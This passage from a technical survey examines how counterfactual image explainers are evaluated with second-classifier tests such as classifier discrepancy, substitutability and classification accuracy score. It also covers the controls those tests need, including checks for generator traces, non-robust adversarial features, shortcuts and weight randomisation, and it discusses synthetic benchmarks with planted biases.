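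Replacing one class at a time gives almost the same training set as the classifier discrepancy test, with real images in one class and synthesised images in the other. Samangouei and colleagues also included outside methods, which the DISC comparison does not include. On the heart scans, they tested CycleGAN, a general method for translating images from one collection into the style of another.

| Images used in training | One class replaced | Other class replaced | Both replaced |
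|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 94% | 64% | 84.1% |
| ExplainGAN | 95.5% | 94.2% | 97.3% |

CycleGAN almost matched ExplainGAN when it replaced one class but did very badly when it replaced the other. Testing only the better direction would have shown hardly any difference between them, which is a good reason to run the test both ways. The DISC table gives results in only one direction for each dataset.

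A classifier trained with ExplainGAN's images also did better when they replaced both classes than when they replaced only one, even though it then had no real images to learn from. This may be because a classifier trained on one real and one synthesised class can tell them apart partly by traces of the synthesis, which don't help it classify real test images.

### Classification accuracy score

Researchers who build generative models use the same test to find out whether generated images could replace real data. Their models make an image from a class label alone, with no query image. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every image in the training set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a generated image of the same class. They then trained a standard classifier on the generated images and measured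 its accuracy on real ones. They call this accuracy the classification accuracy score. They argue that if a generator has captured the data, training on its images should lead to about the same performance as training on the originals.

They say the idea had already been invented independently at least four times. One team, working on medical data, called it "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real". Another called it GAN-train and paired it with GAN-test, in which a classifier trained on real images classifies generated ones. GAN-test is essentially the oracle check from the previous section. According to Ravuri and Vinyals, GAN-test roughly measures precision (the share of generated images that belong to their class), and GAN-train roughly measures recall (how much of the class the generated images cover).

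The distinction also applies to explainers. Suppose an explainer gives every face the same broad, toothy grin. An oracle would classify nearly all the results as smiling, so the explainer would score very well. But a second classifier trained on these images might never learn to recognise a faint, closed-mouth smile, and would make mistakes on real photographs. Classifier discrepancy can therefore detect a lack of variety that an oracle misses.

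The results on ImageNet also cast doubt on FID. At a resolution of 256 pixels, a classifier trained on real images was 73.1% accurate. Accuracy fell to 42.7% when the classifier was trained on images from BigGAN-deep, then one of the best generators, and to 54.8% with images from VQ-VAE-2, a different kind of generator. Yet BigGAN-deep had the better FID, 11.8 compared with 38.1 for VQ-VAE-2 (lower is better). So generated images can be statistically similar to real ones and still be poor data for training a classifier.

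Later generators have closed most of the gap between training on generated images and training on real ones. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports a score of 69.24% for images from a fine-tuned diffusion model, about four points below the score for real data. For some individual classes, the classifier trained on generated images outperformed the one trained on real images. The difference between the two classifiers can therefore be negative, and the formula for classifier discrepancy also allows negative values.

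The tests differ mainly in what the training set contains.

| Test | Training set of the second classifier | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier discrepancy | Real images of one class, and counterfactual images made from those same images | Accuracy lost, compared with real data |
| Substitutability, one class replaced | Real images of one class, counterfactual images for the other | Share of the original accuracy, or the accuracy itself |
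| Substitutability, both classes replaced | Only synthesised images | The same |
| Classification accuracy score | Only generated images, made from class labels | The accuracy itself |

These differences affect what a poor score means. A generator that works from labels has to generate the whole image, so it can score poorly because its backgrounds or camera angles are too uniform. An explainer keeps the people, poses and backgrounds of its query images, so a poor classifier discrepancy depends more on the changes it made. However, if both classes consist of synthesised images, the second classifier is less able to use the difference between real and synthesised images.

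Each of these tests requires training at least one new classifier per explainer, and several to measure how much the score varies. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals put the cost of one ImageNet run at about $15 for ten hours of computing, or $85 for 45 minutes on faster hardware. Training on 10,000 small face photographs should cost far less, so cost is hardly a reason to omit the test.

### A score without its reference

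Ghandeharioun and colleagues made substitutability one of their five criteria. They took it from *ExplainGAN* and treated it as the same measure as the classification accuracy score. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) uses this version of the measure to compare its own explainer with DISSECT.

DifCluE is meant for classes that contain several distinct groups. In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues gave the same label to photographs of people with blond hair and photographs of people with bangs. Their method compresses each photograph into a short code, sorts the codes into clusters, and moves a query image's code towards each cluster in turn. Ideally, one counterfactual image then shows blond hair and the other shows bangs.

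| Second classifier's result on real images | DISSECT | DifCluE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Precision | 96.9% | 90.4% |
| Recall | 87.6% | 86.5% |

The table doesn't really support any comparison between the two, although Jain and colleagues call them comparable. The three figures for DISSECT are identical to those Ghandeharioun and colleagues had published for the biased smile classifier, so Jain and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of running DISSECT on the new task. If so, one column shows how well a classifier learned to detect smiles, and the other shows how well a classifier learned to detect blond hair or bangs. Even classifiers trained on real images might well have had different accuracies on the two tasks.

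Reporting each score as a difference from the accuracy on real data, or as a fraction of it, would have reduced this problem. Ghandeharioun and colleagues give that accuracy for their task, 92.7%, and the score for DISSECT's images is less than one point lower. Jain and colleagues don't give it for theirs, so their 88.1% could be close to the accuracy on real data or several points below it.

### Adding counterfactual images to real ones

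If counterfactual images contain what is typical of a class, they might also be useful as extra training data. Cao and colleagues tested this with Galaxy10 DECaLS, which contains about 18,000 photographs of galaxies sorted into ten classes by shape. They trained a weak classifier on 20% of the data and used their explainer, LeapFactual, to turn each galaxy in that 20% into each of the nine other classes. They labelled the resulting images with their target classes, added some or all of them to the real 20%, and trained new classifiers on the mixture.

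LeapFactual makes two kinds of counterfactual image. For the standard kind, it stops editing the image once the weak classifier's prediction has changed. For the kind the paper calls reliable, it continues past that point and adds more features of the target class, because the boundary the classifier has learned may not be the true one.

| Share of the counterfactual images added | Standard | Reliable |
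|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.75% | 81.63% |
| 50% | 79.68% | 81.97% |
| 100% | 79.67% | 82.37% |

Accuracy on real test images was 81.07% with 20% of the real training data and no counterfactual images, and 85.30% with all the real training data. Adding the standard images therefore lowered accuracy slightly, although about 98% of them had changed the weak classifier's prediction as intended. The reliable images helped more as their number grew. Adding all of them raised accuracy by 1.3 points, a little under a third of the gain from adding the other 80% of the real data. The differences are small but several times larger than the reported uncertainties of about 0.2 points for the mixtures.

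A strong classifier trained on all the data assigned only 47% of the standard images to the target class, compared with 82% of the reliable ones, which may explain why the two kinds differ. If this classifier is roughly right, more than half the standard images had the wrong label. They did perhaps surprisingly little damage, probably because the mixture also contained real images. For the same reason, this experiment is a less sensitive test of an explainer than classifier discrepancy, in which the second classifier is trained without real examples of the target class.

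Some of the gain may also come from the labels withheld from the new classifiers. Cao and colleagues chose the settings for the reliable images using the strong classifier, which had been trained on all the labels, including the 80% they withheld. The effect may be small, because this information could reach the new classifiers only through a few settings, but someone with only 20% of the labels could not have chosen those settings in the same way.

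Earlier results for ordinary generated images were weaker. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the full ImageNet training set, those from BigGAN-deep raised top-5 accuracy by 0.2%, and all the others they tried made the classifier worse. Cao and colleagues started with far less real data, which leaves more room for improvement, and they recommend reliable counterfactuals mainly for small datasets and rare classes.

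The images that were better for training were also further from their query images. The average perceptual distance (LPIPS) rose from 0.065 for the standard images to 0.132 for the reliable ones made with 25 additional steps. The smaller change may be more useful to someone who wants to know what changed this classifier's decision, even though it often fails to show a convincing galaxy of the target class.

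## How the second-classifier test can mislead, and the controls it needs

A good explainer can get a poor classifier discrepancy score if its generator leaves artifacts in every image it produces. A poor explainer can get a good score in three ways. The second classifier may learn from changes that people can't see, the explainer may add a shortcut that the original classifier also uses, or the generator may add convincing smiles without using the original classifier. Thiagarajan and colleagues' procedure doesn't check for these problems, but an evaluator can add a check for each.

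### Traces of the generator

The explainer generates only the class-1 images in the second classifier's training set, and few explainers leave the rest of a photograph unchanged. DISC's deep image prior, for example, redraws the whole face, which may smooth the skin or blur fine hair far from the mouth. These traces may be easier to detect than a smile. If so, the second classifier learns to separate photographs from synthesised images, and it labels every test image "not smiling" because they are all photographs. It then scores 50% on a balanced test set, however good the synthesised smiles were.

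When this happens, the second classifier correctly classifies nearly all the real unsmiling faces and misclassifies nearly all the real smiling ones, yet it does almost perfectly on new images prepared in the same way as its training set. An explainer that adds only meaningless noise produces the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't identify the cause.

The control is to pass the class-0 images through the same generator without changing their class. For DISC, this means running the whole search with "not smiling" as the target. For an explainer that searches a latent space, it means compressing and rebuilding each photograph. Both classes then carry the generator's traces, so the second classifier has to rely on other differences between them.

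As an invented example, suppose the original classifier is 92% accurate and the test set has 500 unsmiling and 500 smiling faces. Without the control, the second classifier gets 490 unsmiling and 60 smiling faces right, for an accuracy of 55% and a discrepancy of 0.37. With the control, it gets 460 and 410 right, for an accuracy of 87% and a discrepancy of 0.05. Most of the original discrepancy was therefore due to traces. If the explainer had added only noise, the noise would still mark only class 1, and the discrepancy would stay near 0.4.

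Rebuilding an unchanged face may leave fainter traces than adding a smile, so the control can be incomplete. Another option is to synthesise both classes, as Samangouei and colleagues did with heart scans. For faces, this means also turning smiling faces into unsmiling ones. Both classes then have comparable edits, but the score also depends on how well the explainer removes smiles.

Traces can't have dominated DISC's best result on faces, a discrepancy of 0.08, because if they had, the second classifier would have been close to guessing. They could account for part of the baseline's discrepancy of 0.31, because the baseline's smoothness penalty favours flat patches across the whole image, which a network could easily detect.

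### Patterns that a network can learn and a person can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a new classifier can learn a great deal about real images from adversarial changes. This contradicts the second-classifier test's assumption that a new classifier learns nothing about real images from such changes.

In one experiment, researchers took each image in a training set, chose a different class as a target, and changed the pixels very slightly until a standard classifier assigned the image to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the results looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a deer labelled "dog". The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

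In one version, they picked each target at random. In the other, the original class determined the target, so every deer, for example, had the target "dog". They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

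Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The results with fixed targets are more striking, because a classifier that learned from the visible animal would label real deer "dog" and get almost everything wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this by dividing features into robust and non-robust ones. A feature here is any function φ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change δ that an attacker may make:

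$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\varphi(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps classify real photographs, but a change too small to see can reverse it. Standard adversarial changes reverse many such features at once, so the altered deer contains some of the features that distinguish dogs, but only a network can use them.

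With random targets on Restricted ImageNet, the new classifier's accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than with training on the original data. With DISC's best version, the loss on faces was 8 points. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and Ilyas and colleagues altered every class instead of one. Still, a loss of this size can evidently come from training on images in which a person sees no trace of the target class.

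An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes even closer to what DISC does. They altered an image until the classifier's internal features for it matched those for an unrelated image, then gave it the unrelated image's label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 with two source classifiers in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The images made with a standard classifier still looked like the originals, while those made with an adversarially trained classifier visibly resembled their new class. New classifiers trained on the two sets scored 81.5% and 84.5% respectively on real images, compared with 94.1% for ordinary training data. An evaluator would hardly guess from these accuracies alone that people could recognise the new class in only one of the sets.

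#### The replies and later work

Some adversarial changes contain no learnable features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built changes that fooled one classifier but not others. At each step, the search moved the image towards the target class for the attacked classifier while keeping ten other classifiers on the original class. The attack fooled the intended classifier about 99% of the time, but a newly trained one only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how the search limited the size of the change. Standard attacks of the same size fooled the new classifier 52.1% and 82.5% of the time, respectively.

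Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. Classifiers trained on the new kind of image scored 2.5% and 2.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 23.7% and 33.2% for those trained on standard adversarial images. Guessing would score 10%, but the classifiers trained on the new images did worse because they had learned from the visible objects and repeated the wrong labels. The second-classifier test should therefore detect an explainer whose changes exploit the quirks of one network, but it is much less likely to detect changes that also work on other networks.

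Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, the original team, accepted this result in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and they took Nakkiran's finding as further evidence that the changes that carry over between networks are the ones containing such features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested instead that an attack with random targets might add very faint versions of features that people do use, and that the new classifier might learn from those. Goh trained a simple linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with a total of 63.3%. (Goh gives the total as 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet figure.) Part of the random-target result may therefore come from faint but ordinary features. With fixed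 targets the linear classifier scored only 6.81%, so Goh found no sign of leakage there. Both possibilities are a problem for someone judging explainers, since a smile too faint for anyone to notice isn't an interpretable change either.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of adversarial change is. They trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random weights, measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output, and divided that by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the change affects the copies about as much as a real change of class would, and a result near 0 means that it exploits only the attacked classifier. When the attack could shift each pixel by at most 3 of the 255 brightness steps, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10. With a limit of 8 steps, still only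 about 3% of the brightness range, the share fell to 0.2%. A plain gradient search therefore finds mostly learnable patterns when it can change the image slightly more.

They also reproduced the earlier training results, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed targets. When the changes were built not to carry over, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so they overlap and interfere. An attack can activate many overlapping features slightly, and their combined effect imitates a feature that isn't there. On this account, training on attacked images works because the attacks contain mixtures of useful features. In toy networks that represent 100 features with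 20 units, reducing the overlap made attacks less effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether training against attacks reduces overlap, and only indirectly. The dispute matters little for evaluating explainers, since either way a network can learn from changes that mean nothing to a person.

#### Controls for invisible patterns

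The simplest control is to run the test on an ordinary adversarial attack as if it were an explainer. The evaluator attacks the same classifier with the same query images, keeps the changes too small to see, and trains a second classifier on the results. If the attack scores 0.20 and the explainer 0.08 (again, invented numbers), the explainer's images contain something useful that the attack's do not. If both score 0.08, the test gives no reason to prefer the explainer.

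Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, suggest another one. They trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. One fills in hidden parts of an image, one removes noise, and one learns to match altered copies of the same image. They trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features did much better with labelled training than with the other methods.

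An evaluator could likewise train the second classifier in two stages, first on the images without labels, then using the labels to train only a final linear layer. Faint patterns that matter only because they predict the label should then be less useful to the classifier. But it might also miss a small, visible smile, so a poor result would be ambiguous. Li and colleagues tested the idea on extracted features, not on the output of explainers.

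Blurring the synthesised images before training takes less work but is less reliable, because a blur can evidently remove more than invisible noise. When Chowdhury and colleagues blurred counterfactual digits from the explainer ExpGAN, the share still assigned to the target class fell from 100% to 61%, even though they describe ExpGAN's digits as resembling the target.

None of these controls involves a viewer, so passing all of them doesn't show that anyone can read the change. Ilyas and colleagues go further, arguing that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier as long as classifiers rely on non-robust features. They add that methods which force explanations to look natural hide features that the classifier uses. DISC's image priors force explanations to look natural in this way. An explainer that shows a clean, readable smile may have left out part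 of what drove the decision.

### Shortcuts that both classifiers learn

In a made-up example, a small printed tag appears on 95% of the smiling faces in a dataset and on 5% of the others, and the original classifier relies entirely on the tag. Adding a tag is enough to change the prediction, so the explainer adds one to every unsmiling face and leaves the mouth unchanged.

The second classifier's training set now contains photographs of unsmiling faces, 5% of which have tags, and "smiling" images that all have tags. It learns that a tag means "smiling". If the test photographs come from the same dataset, both classifiers get 95% of each class right, and the discrepancy is zero. The discrepancy is also zero on test photographs where tags and smiles are independent, because both classifiers score 50%. If a share q of the faces in each class has a tag, each classifier gets q of the smiling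 faces and 1 − q of the others right, which averages to one half.

The zero is accurate in one sense, since the explainer has found the features this classifier uses to label a face "smiling". But nobody could learn from these images what a smile looks like. Readers can't see this problem in either case if a paper reports only the difference. In the second case, they could see it from the accuracies, because neither classifier does better than guessing.

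The control replaces the original classifier in the comparison with one trained on unbiased data, where the tag doesn't predict the smile. Suppose this reference classifier is 92% accurate with or without tags.

| Classifier | Accuracy when tags go with smiles | Accuracy when tags and smiles are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Original, relies on the tag | 95% | 50% |
| Second, trained on images with added tags | 95% | 50% |
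| Second, trained on images with added smiles | 92% | 92% |
| Reference, trained on unbiased photographs | 92% | 92% |

On the independent test set, the tag explainer now has a discrepancy of 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42. The evaluator has to change both the reference and the test set, because on the biased test set the second classifier trained on tags beats the reference by three points. The discrepancy would then be −0.03, and the explainer would look excellent.

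The explainer in the third row adds real smiles and no tags. Its discrepancy is 0.03 in the ordinary test on biased photographs, slightly worse than that of the explainer that adds only tags, but zero with the control. It is better for showing people what smiling looks like, although it misrepresents a classifier that relies only on tags.

With this control, as with a balanced oracle, someone has to know about the tag to remove its influence. Bender and colleagues could build unbiased data for their copyright tag because they had added the tag themselves. When the shortcut is unknown, the best substitute is probably a test set from a different source, such as another hospital or photo agency, where the same shortcut is less likely to appear.

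#### Shortcuts that pass through the choice of images

A new classifier can inherit what an old one learned even if nobody edits any pixels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and it still did well on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues suggest an explanation. A classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog". A new model trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which often holds for real frogs.

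The standard second-classifier procedure largely avoids this by pairing each query image with its edited version. An evaluator can easily undo that protection by discarding the counterfactual images that failed to flip the prediction. Suppose an explainer adds only noise, which flips the prediction only for faces that already look close to smiling. If the evaluator keeps just those successes as class 1 but all 5,000 originals as class 0, faint smiles will be more common in class 1. The second classifier can then learn something about smiling even though the explainer never drew a smile. An evaluator who drops a failed image should also drop the photograph it came from.

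### Explainers that ignore the classifier

For a given original classifier and test set, the first term of the discrepancy, acc(f, X_test), is the same for every explainer. The ranking therefore depends only on the second classifier's accuracy, which depends only on the images the explainer makes. The score doesn't measure whether the explainer used the original classifier to make them.

A generator that has learned from labelled photographs to draw convincing smiles can therefore have a discrepancy close to zero, even though its images contain no information about the original classifier. The flip rate may not reveal the problem either, because the generator's smiles will flip most predictions if the classifier responds even partly to mouths.

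#### Randomising the classifier's weights

One way to find out is to damage the classifier and see whether the explanations change. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) used this test in *GANMEX* on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. Their method produces a realistic image of the target class that stays close to the query image. They use this image as a reference point for heatmaps, but it is also a counterfactual image as this report uses the term.

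GANMEX builds on StarGAN, a general tool for translating images between classes. StarGAN trains its own network to check whether a translated image belongs to the target class. Shih and colleagues replaced that network with the classifier they wanted to explain and kept the classifier's weights fixed. The generator is therefore trained to produce a realistic image that stays close to the original and that this classifier assigns to the target class. For comparison, they trained a similar GAN that used its own class-checking network instead of the classifier.

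Shih and colleagues then replaced the weights of a digit classifier with random numbers of the same overall size, starting with the output layer and working back towards the input. With the intact classifier, GANMEX and the stand-alone GAN had produced similar images. As more layers were randomized, GANMEX's images changed, while the stand-alone GAN's stayed the same. They show this in pictures and give no score.

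The stand-alone GAN was almost bound to fail the test, since it had no connection to the classifier. Its failure still matters because its images had looked as good as GANMEX's beforehand, so a viewer or a second classifier would have had little reason to reject them. The test is most informative for explainers between these extremes, such as diffusion methods in which the classifier only slightly steers a powerful generator. How much the images change when the classifier breaks down indicates how much the classifier contributed.

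The second-classifier test could measure how much the explanations change when the original classifier is randomised. The evaluator runs the explainer once with the intact classifier and once with the randomised one, and trains a second classifier on each set of images. If the accuracies are 88% and 52%, for example, the explainer needed the original classifier to find the smile. If both are 88%, the smile came from the generator. In both runs, the evaluator should keep the images that fail to reach the target class, because a randomised classifier may never output that class and dropping its failures could leave nothing to train on.

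Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an explainer is faithful to the classifier. An adversarial attack would pass, because it changes completely when the classifier's weights change. The test rules out explainers that ignore the classifier, but an explainer that passes may still describe the classifier poorly.

#### Faithful or merely plausible

More recent work tries to measure faithfulness directly. Chowdhury and colleagues call a counterfactual image faithful to the degree that it is consistent with what the classifier has learned. Their explainer, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror. It moves the query image's features towards their reflection by a chosen amount k, and a generator then produces the counterfactual image. At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 the confidences for the two classes have swapped.

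Since the method fixes the intended features z_k in advance, Chowdhury and colleagues can feed the finished image G(z_k) back into the classifier's feature extractor F and compare:

$$\text{feature error}=\|z_k-F(G(z_k))\|,\qquad \text{confidence error}=|\,p(z_k)-p(F(G(z_k)))\,|$$

Here p is the classifier's confidence. If the intended confidence in the target class is 70% and the image gets 68%, the confidence error is 0.02. Both measures should be low. Other explainers don't specify target features, so Chowdhury and colleagues report these scores only for their own method. The scores therefore can't show whether it is more faithful than other methods.

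A low feature error also doesn't mean that people can interpret the image. In the feature-matching experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the altered images closely matched their targets' internal features but still looked like the original images. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained a generator with a simple penalty on the distance between the counterfactual and the query image, it began adding imperceptible noise that changed the classification. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between images roughly in proportion to distances between features. Even so, the first image past the boundary was adversarial for the blood cells they show and for two of their three clothing examples, and clearer changes appeared only closer to k = 1.

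Tying a generator more closely to the classifier therefore makes its changes more likely to depend on the classifier, but also more likely to be adversarial. Evaluators who add the randomisation test should also run the comparison with an adversarial attack, since an explainer can easily pass one and fail the other.

### What the scores support once the controls are in place

Suppose an explainer still has a low classifier discrepancy with an unbiased reference and test set, clearly beats an adversarial attack, and loses its advantage when the classifier's weights are random. An evaluator can then conclude that the explainer's images contain much of what separates the two classes in the world, and that the explainer needed the classifier to produce those images. This is good evidence that the changes are representative of the target class, but not that a person would notice them or that they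 were the main reason for the classifier's decision on any particular photograph.

A high discrepancy supports a negative conclusion only after the evaluator has put the class-0 images through the same generator. If the discrepancy stays high, the second classifier failed to learn the class from the explainer's changes. The explainer may have added noise, or the smiles it generated may have been too uniform.

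A high discrepancy from the unbiased reference may also come from a flaw in the original classifier. If that classifier does badly on the unbiased test set too, the explainer may have faithfully shown a shortcut that the classifier uses.

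## Testing explainers on datasets where the right answer is known

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain what a classifier relies on, so an evaluator can't tell whether an explainer has found a shortcut or missed one. Researchers therefore also test explainers on images they generate or alter themselves, which lets them decide which features go with the label.

The procedure usually has four steps:

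1. Generate images from a few factors that a program can set separately, such as the brightness of a square and the brightness of the background behind it.
2. Choose which factor determines the label. To plant a shortcut, make another factor go with it in the training images.
3. Train a classifier on the images and check which factors affect its output.
4. Run the explainer and measure which factors differ between each query image and its counterfactual image.

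Bender and colleagues follow this pattern with a dataset they call Square. Each image shows a small square on a plain background, and four numbers describe it completely: the square's brightness, its horizontal position, its vertical position, and the background's brightness. The label depends only on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5. In the training images, however, the background's brightness correlates with the square's. The background covers more pixels and never moves, so the classifier learns to rely on the background's brightness instead.

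The trained classifier should be checked too, because it may not have learned what the designers intended. On Square, an evaluator could generate images in which the two factors disagree, such as a bright square on a dark background. If, say, the classifier followed the background on 900 out of 1,000 such images, that would show it relies mainly on the background.

For that classifier, a counterfactual image that changes the background but not the square is representative of the target class as the classifier has learned it, though not as the label rule defines it. Most of the experiments below test whether explainers show what the classifier has learned, so the changed background counts as the right answer.

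### Ten pixels in a corner

Hvilshøj and colleagues made FakeMNIST by giving each handwritten digit a random new label and colouring the ten pixels in the top-left corner to match. Because the position of a dot in that corner shows the label regardless of the digit, a perfect counterfactual image moves the dot and leaves the digit unchanged.

They tested the same gradient, prototype and generative explainers as on ordinary digits. To see what each one had changed, they used the label variation score with two oracles, one for the corner labels and one for the digits. The generative explainer strongly affected the corner oracle's output but not the digit oracle's. The other two affected the corner oracle's output less and also changed the digit oracle's, so they had altered pixels unrelated to the label.

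| Explainer | Flip rate | Elastic net distance (lower is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Oracle score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68.1% | 11.6 | 1.22 | 252.5 | 88.3% |
| Prototype | 84.1% | 47.4 | 1.03 | 310.0 | 55.5% |
| Generative | 100% | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 99.98% |

The generative explainer ranks first on every measure, which is reassuring because several of those measures had ranked it lower on ordinary digits or faces. But a good oracle score alone would not have shown that an explainer had kept the digit the same. The gradient explainer scored 88.3% even though it also changed digits, because the digit oracle is not used to calculate that score.

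As on ordinary digits, the explainers did not all explain the same classifier. The gradient and prototype explainers explained the convolutional network, which can still respond slightly to strokes outside the corner, even though only the corner predicts the label in this dataset. Some of their changes to the digits may therefore accurately reflect what that network responds to. An evaluator could test this by combining the same corner pixels with different digits and checking whether the network's output changes.

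### Two colours, one of them missed

Many classifiers rely on more than one feature, and an explainer may find only some of them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested for this with 3D Shapes, a public collection of 480,000 computer-drawn images, each showing one object in a room. Six factors determine each image: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation.

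An image was labelled "coloured correctly" if the object was red or the floor was cyan. Because the two colours vary independently, the classifier's 100% accuracy confirms that it uses both. An image with neither colour has two correct counterfactuals, one with a red object and one with a cyan floor.

Their explainer, DISSECT, builds on Progressive Exaggeration, or EPE, which produces a single series of images for each query image. For a closer comparison, they made EPE-mod, which can produce several series but lacks DISSECT's additional network for making the series differ from one another. CSVAE is an autoencoder that stores information about the label in a separate part of its latent code.

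In the published examples, EPE changed only one of the two colours that determine the class. EPE-mod produced two series, but both changed the same colour. DISSECT turned the floor cyan in one series and the object red in the other.

The table gives substitutability, the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on synthesised ones, for this dataset and two others.

| Explainer | 3D Shapes | SynthDerm | Biased CelebA |
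|---|---|---|---|
| CSVAE | 47.0% | 29.9% | 52.8% |
| EPE | 99.2% | 74.4% | 93.0% |
| EPE-mod | 91.0% | 74.3% | 91.8% |
| DISSECT | 100% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

EPE found only one of the two colours that decide the class in 3D Shapes, yet its substitutability score was 99.2%, less than a point below DISSECT's. An explainer can therefore score nearly perfectly on substitutability without finding every feature the classifier uses.

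The scores on this dataset also make classifiers look better than they are. The floor and the object can each have ten colours, so 10% of the images have a red object, 10% have a cyan floor, and 19% have at least one of the two. A classifier that always answered "no" would be 81% accurate. One that recognised only the red object, or only the cyan floor, would be 91% accurate and would find 52.6% (10 of every 19) of the images that have at least one. The classifier trained on EPE-mod's images was 91.0% accurate and found 52.5% of those images, so it had almost certainly learned just one colour.

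The classifier trained on EPE's images found all of them, so it had somehow learned both. A possible reason is that some query images already had the colour that EPE never added. If EPE kept that colour when it redrew those images, the second classifier could have learned it from them. But this should also have helped EPE-mod, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Other measures were no better at detecting the missing colour. In tests by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the explained classifier gave counterfactual images from EPE, EPE-mod and DISSECT the intended label between 98% and 100% of the time. But distinctness, which measures whether another network can tell which series a change belongs to, was 45.3% for EPE-mod and 100% for DISSECT. EPE has no distinctness score because it makes only one series.

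But an explainer can have high distinctness even when its changes don't matter to the classifier. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also adapted several general-purpose autoencoders to the task. One of them, βTCVAE-mod, had a distinctness of 100%, so its series differed clearly from each other, yet none of the images it was meant to turn into "coloured correctly" received that label.

### Drawn lesions and planted biases

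SynthDerm, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues created for the same paper, contains more than 2,600 simple drawings of skin lesions on six skin tones. A lesion counts as melanoma if it is asymmetrical, has a jagged border, has more than one colour, or is too large to fit in a 40 × 40 pixel square. Surgical markings appear more often beside melanomas, as they do in real clinical photographs, but do not affect the label.

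They set DISSECT to produce five series. Four showed changes in colour, diameter, asymmetry and border, and the fifth mixed surgical markings with colour. EPE-mod produced a single change that only vaguely resembled the real signs of melanoma. DISSECT also had the best substitutability, 81.0%, but the classifier trained on its images missed 36% of the melanomas. CSVAE scored 29.9%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

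Interpreting these scores requires knowing the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report 95.4% accuracy for SynthDerm, with 97.7% precision and 100% recall. These three numbers can't all be right, because a classifier that finds every melanoma and is wrong about only 2.3% of the lesions it labels melanoma must be more than 97% accurate. The figures for the biased CelebA photographs have the same problem.

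Both sets of figures are consistent if the numbers are in the order accuracy, precision, recall, as in the columns of the results tables. The accuracy on real data would then be 97.7% for SynthDerm and 95.4%, not 92.7%, for CelebA. Training on DISSECT's images would therefore have lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the lesions and 3.5 on the faces. With the printed accuracy of 92.7%, the loss on the faces would be less than one point.

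On the biased CelebA photographs, EPE scored slightly higher than DISSECT on substitutability (93.0% compared with 91.9%), even though it gave users less information. EPE makes only one series, so it can't separate blond hair from bangs as DISSECT did.

DISSECT also had an advantage on these datasets that it wouldn't have in practice. The user has to choose how many series it produces, and for the photographs Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose two, the number of biases they had planted. Someone explaining an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know how many to ask for. People in the positive photographs were also smiling, so the classifier could have relied on the mouth as well, and two series would have been too few to show that separately. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the user must choose the number and that DISSECT may not find every bias.

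The results also depend on how much weight DISSECT's training gives to making its series of images distinct from each other. On the faces, raising this weight from 0.1 to 2 increased distinctness from 82% to 95%. Raising it to 10 increased distinctness only to 96%, while the share of counterfactual images that the explained classifier gave the intended label fell from 99% to 52%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose the weight partly by looking at the images, which is harder to do well when nobody knows what the images should show.

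### Backgrounds, copyright tags and hospitals

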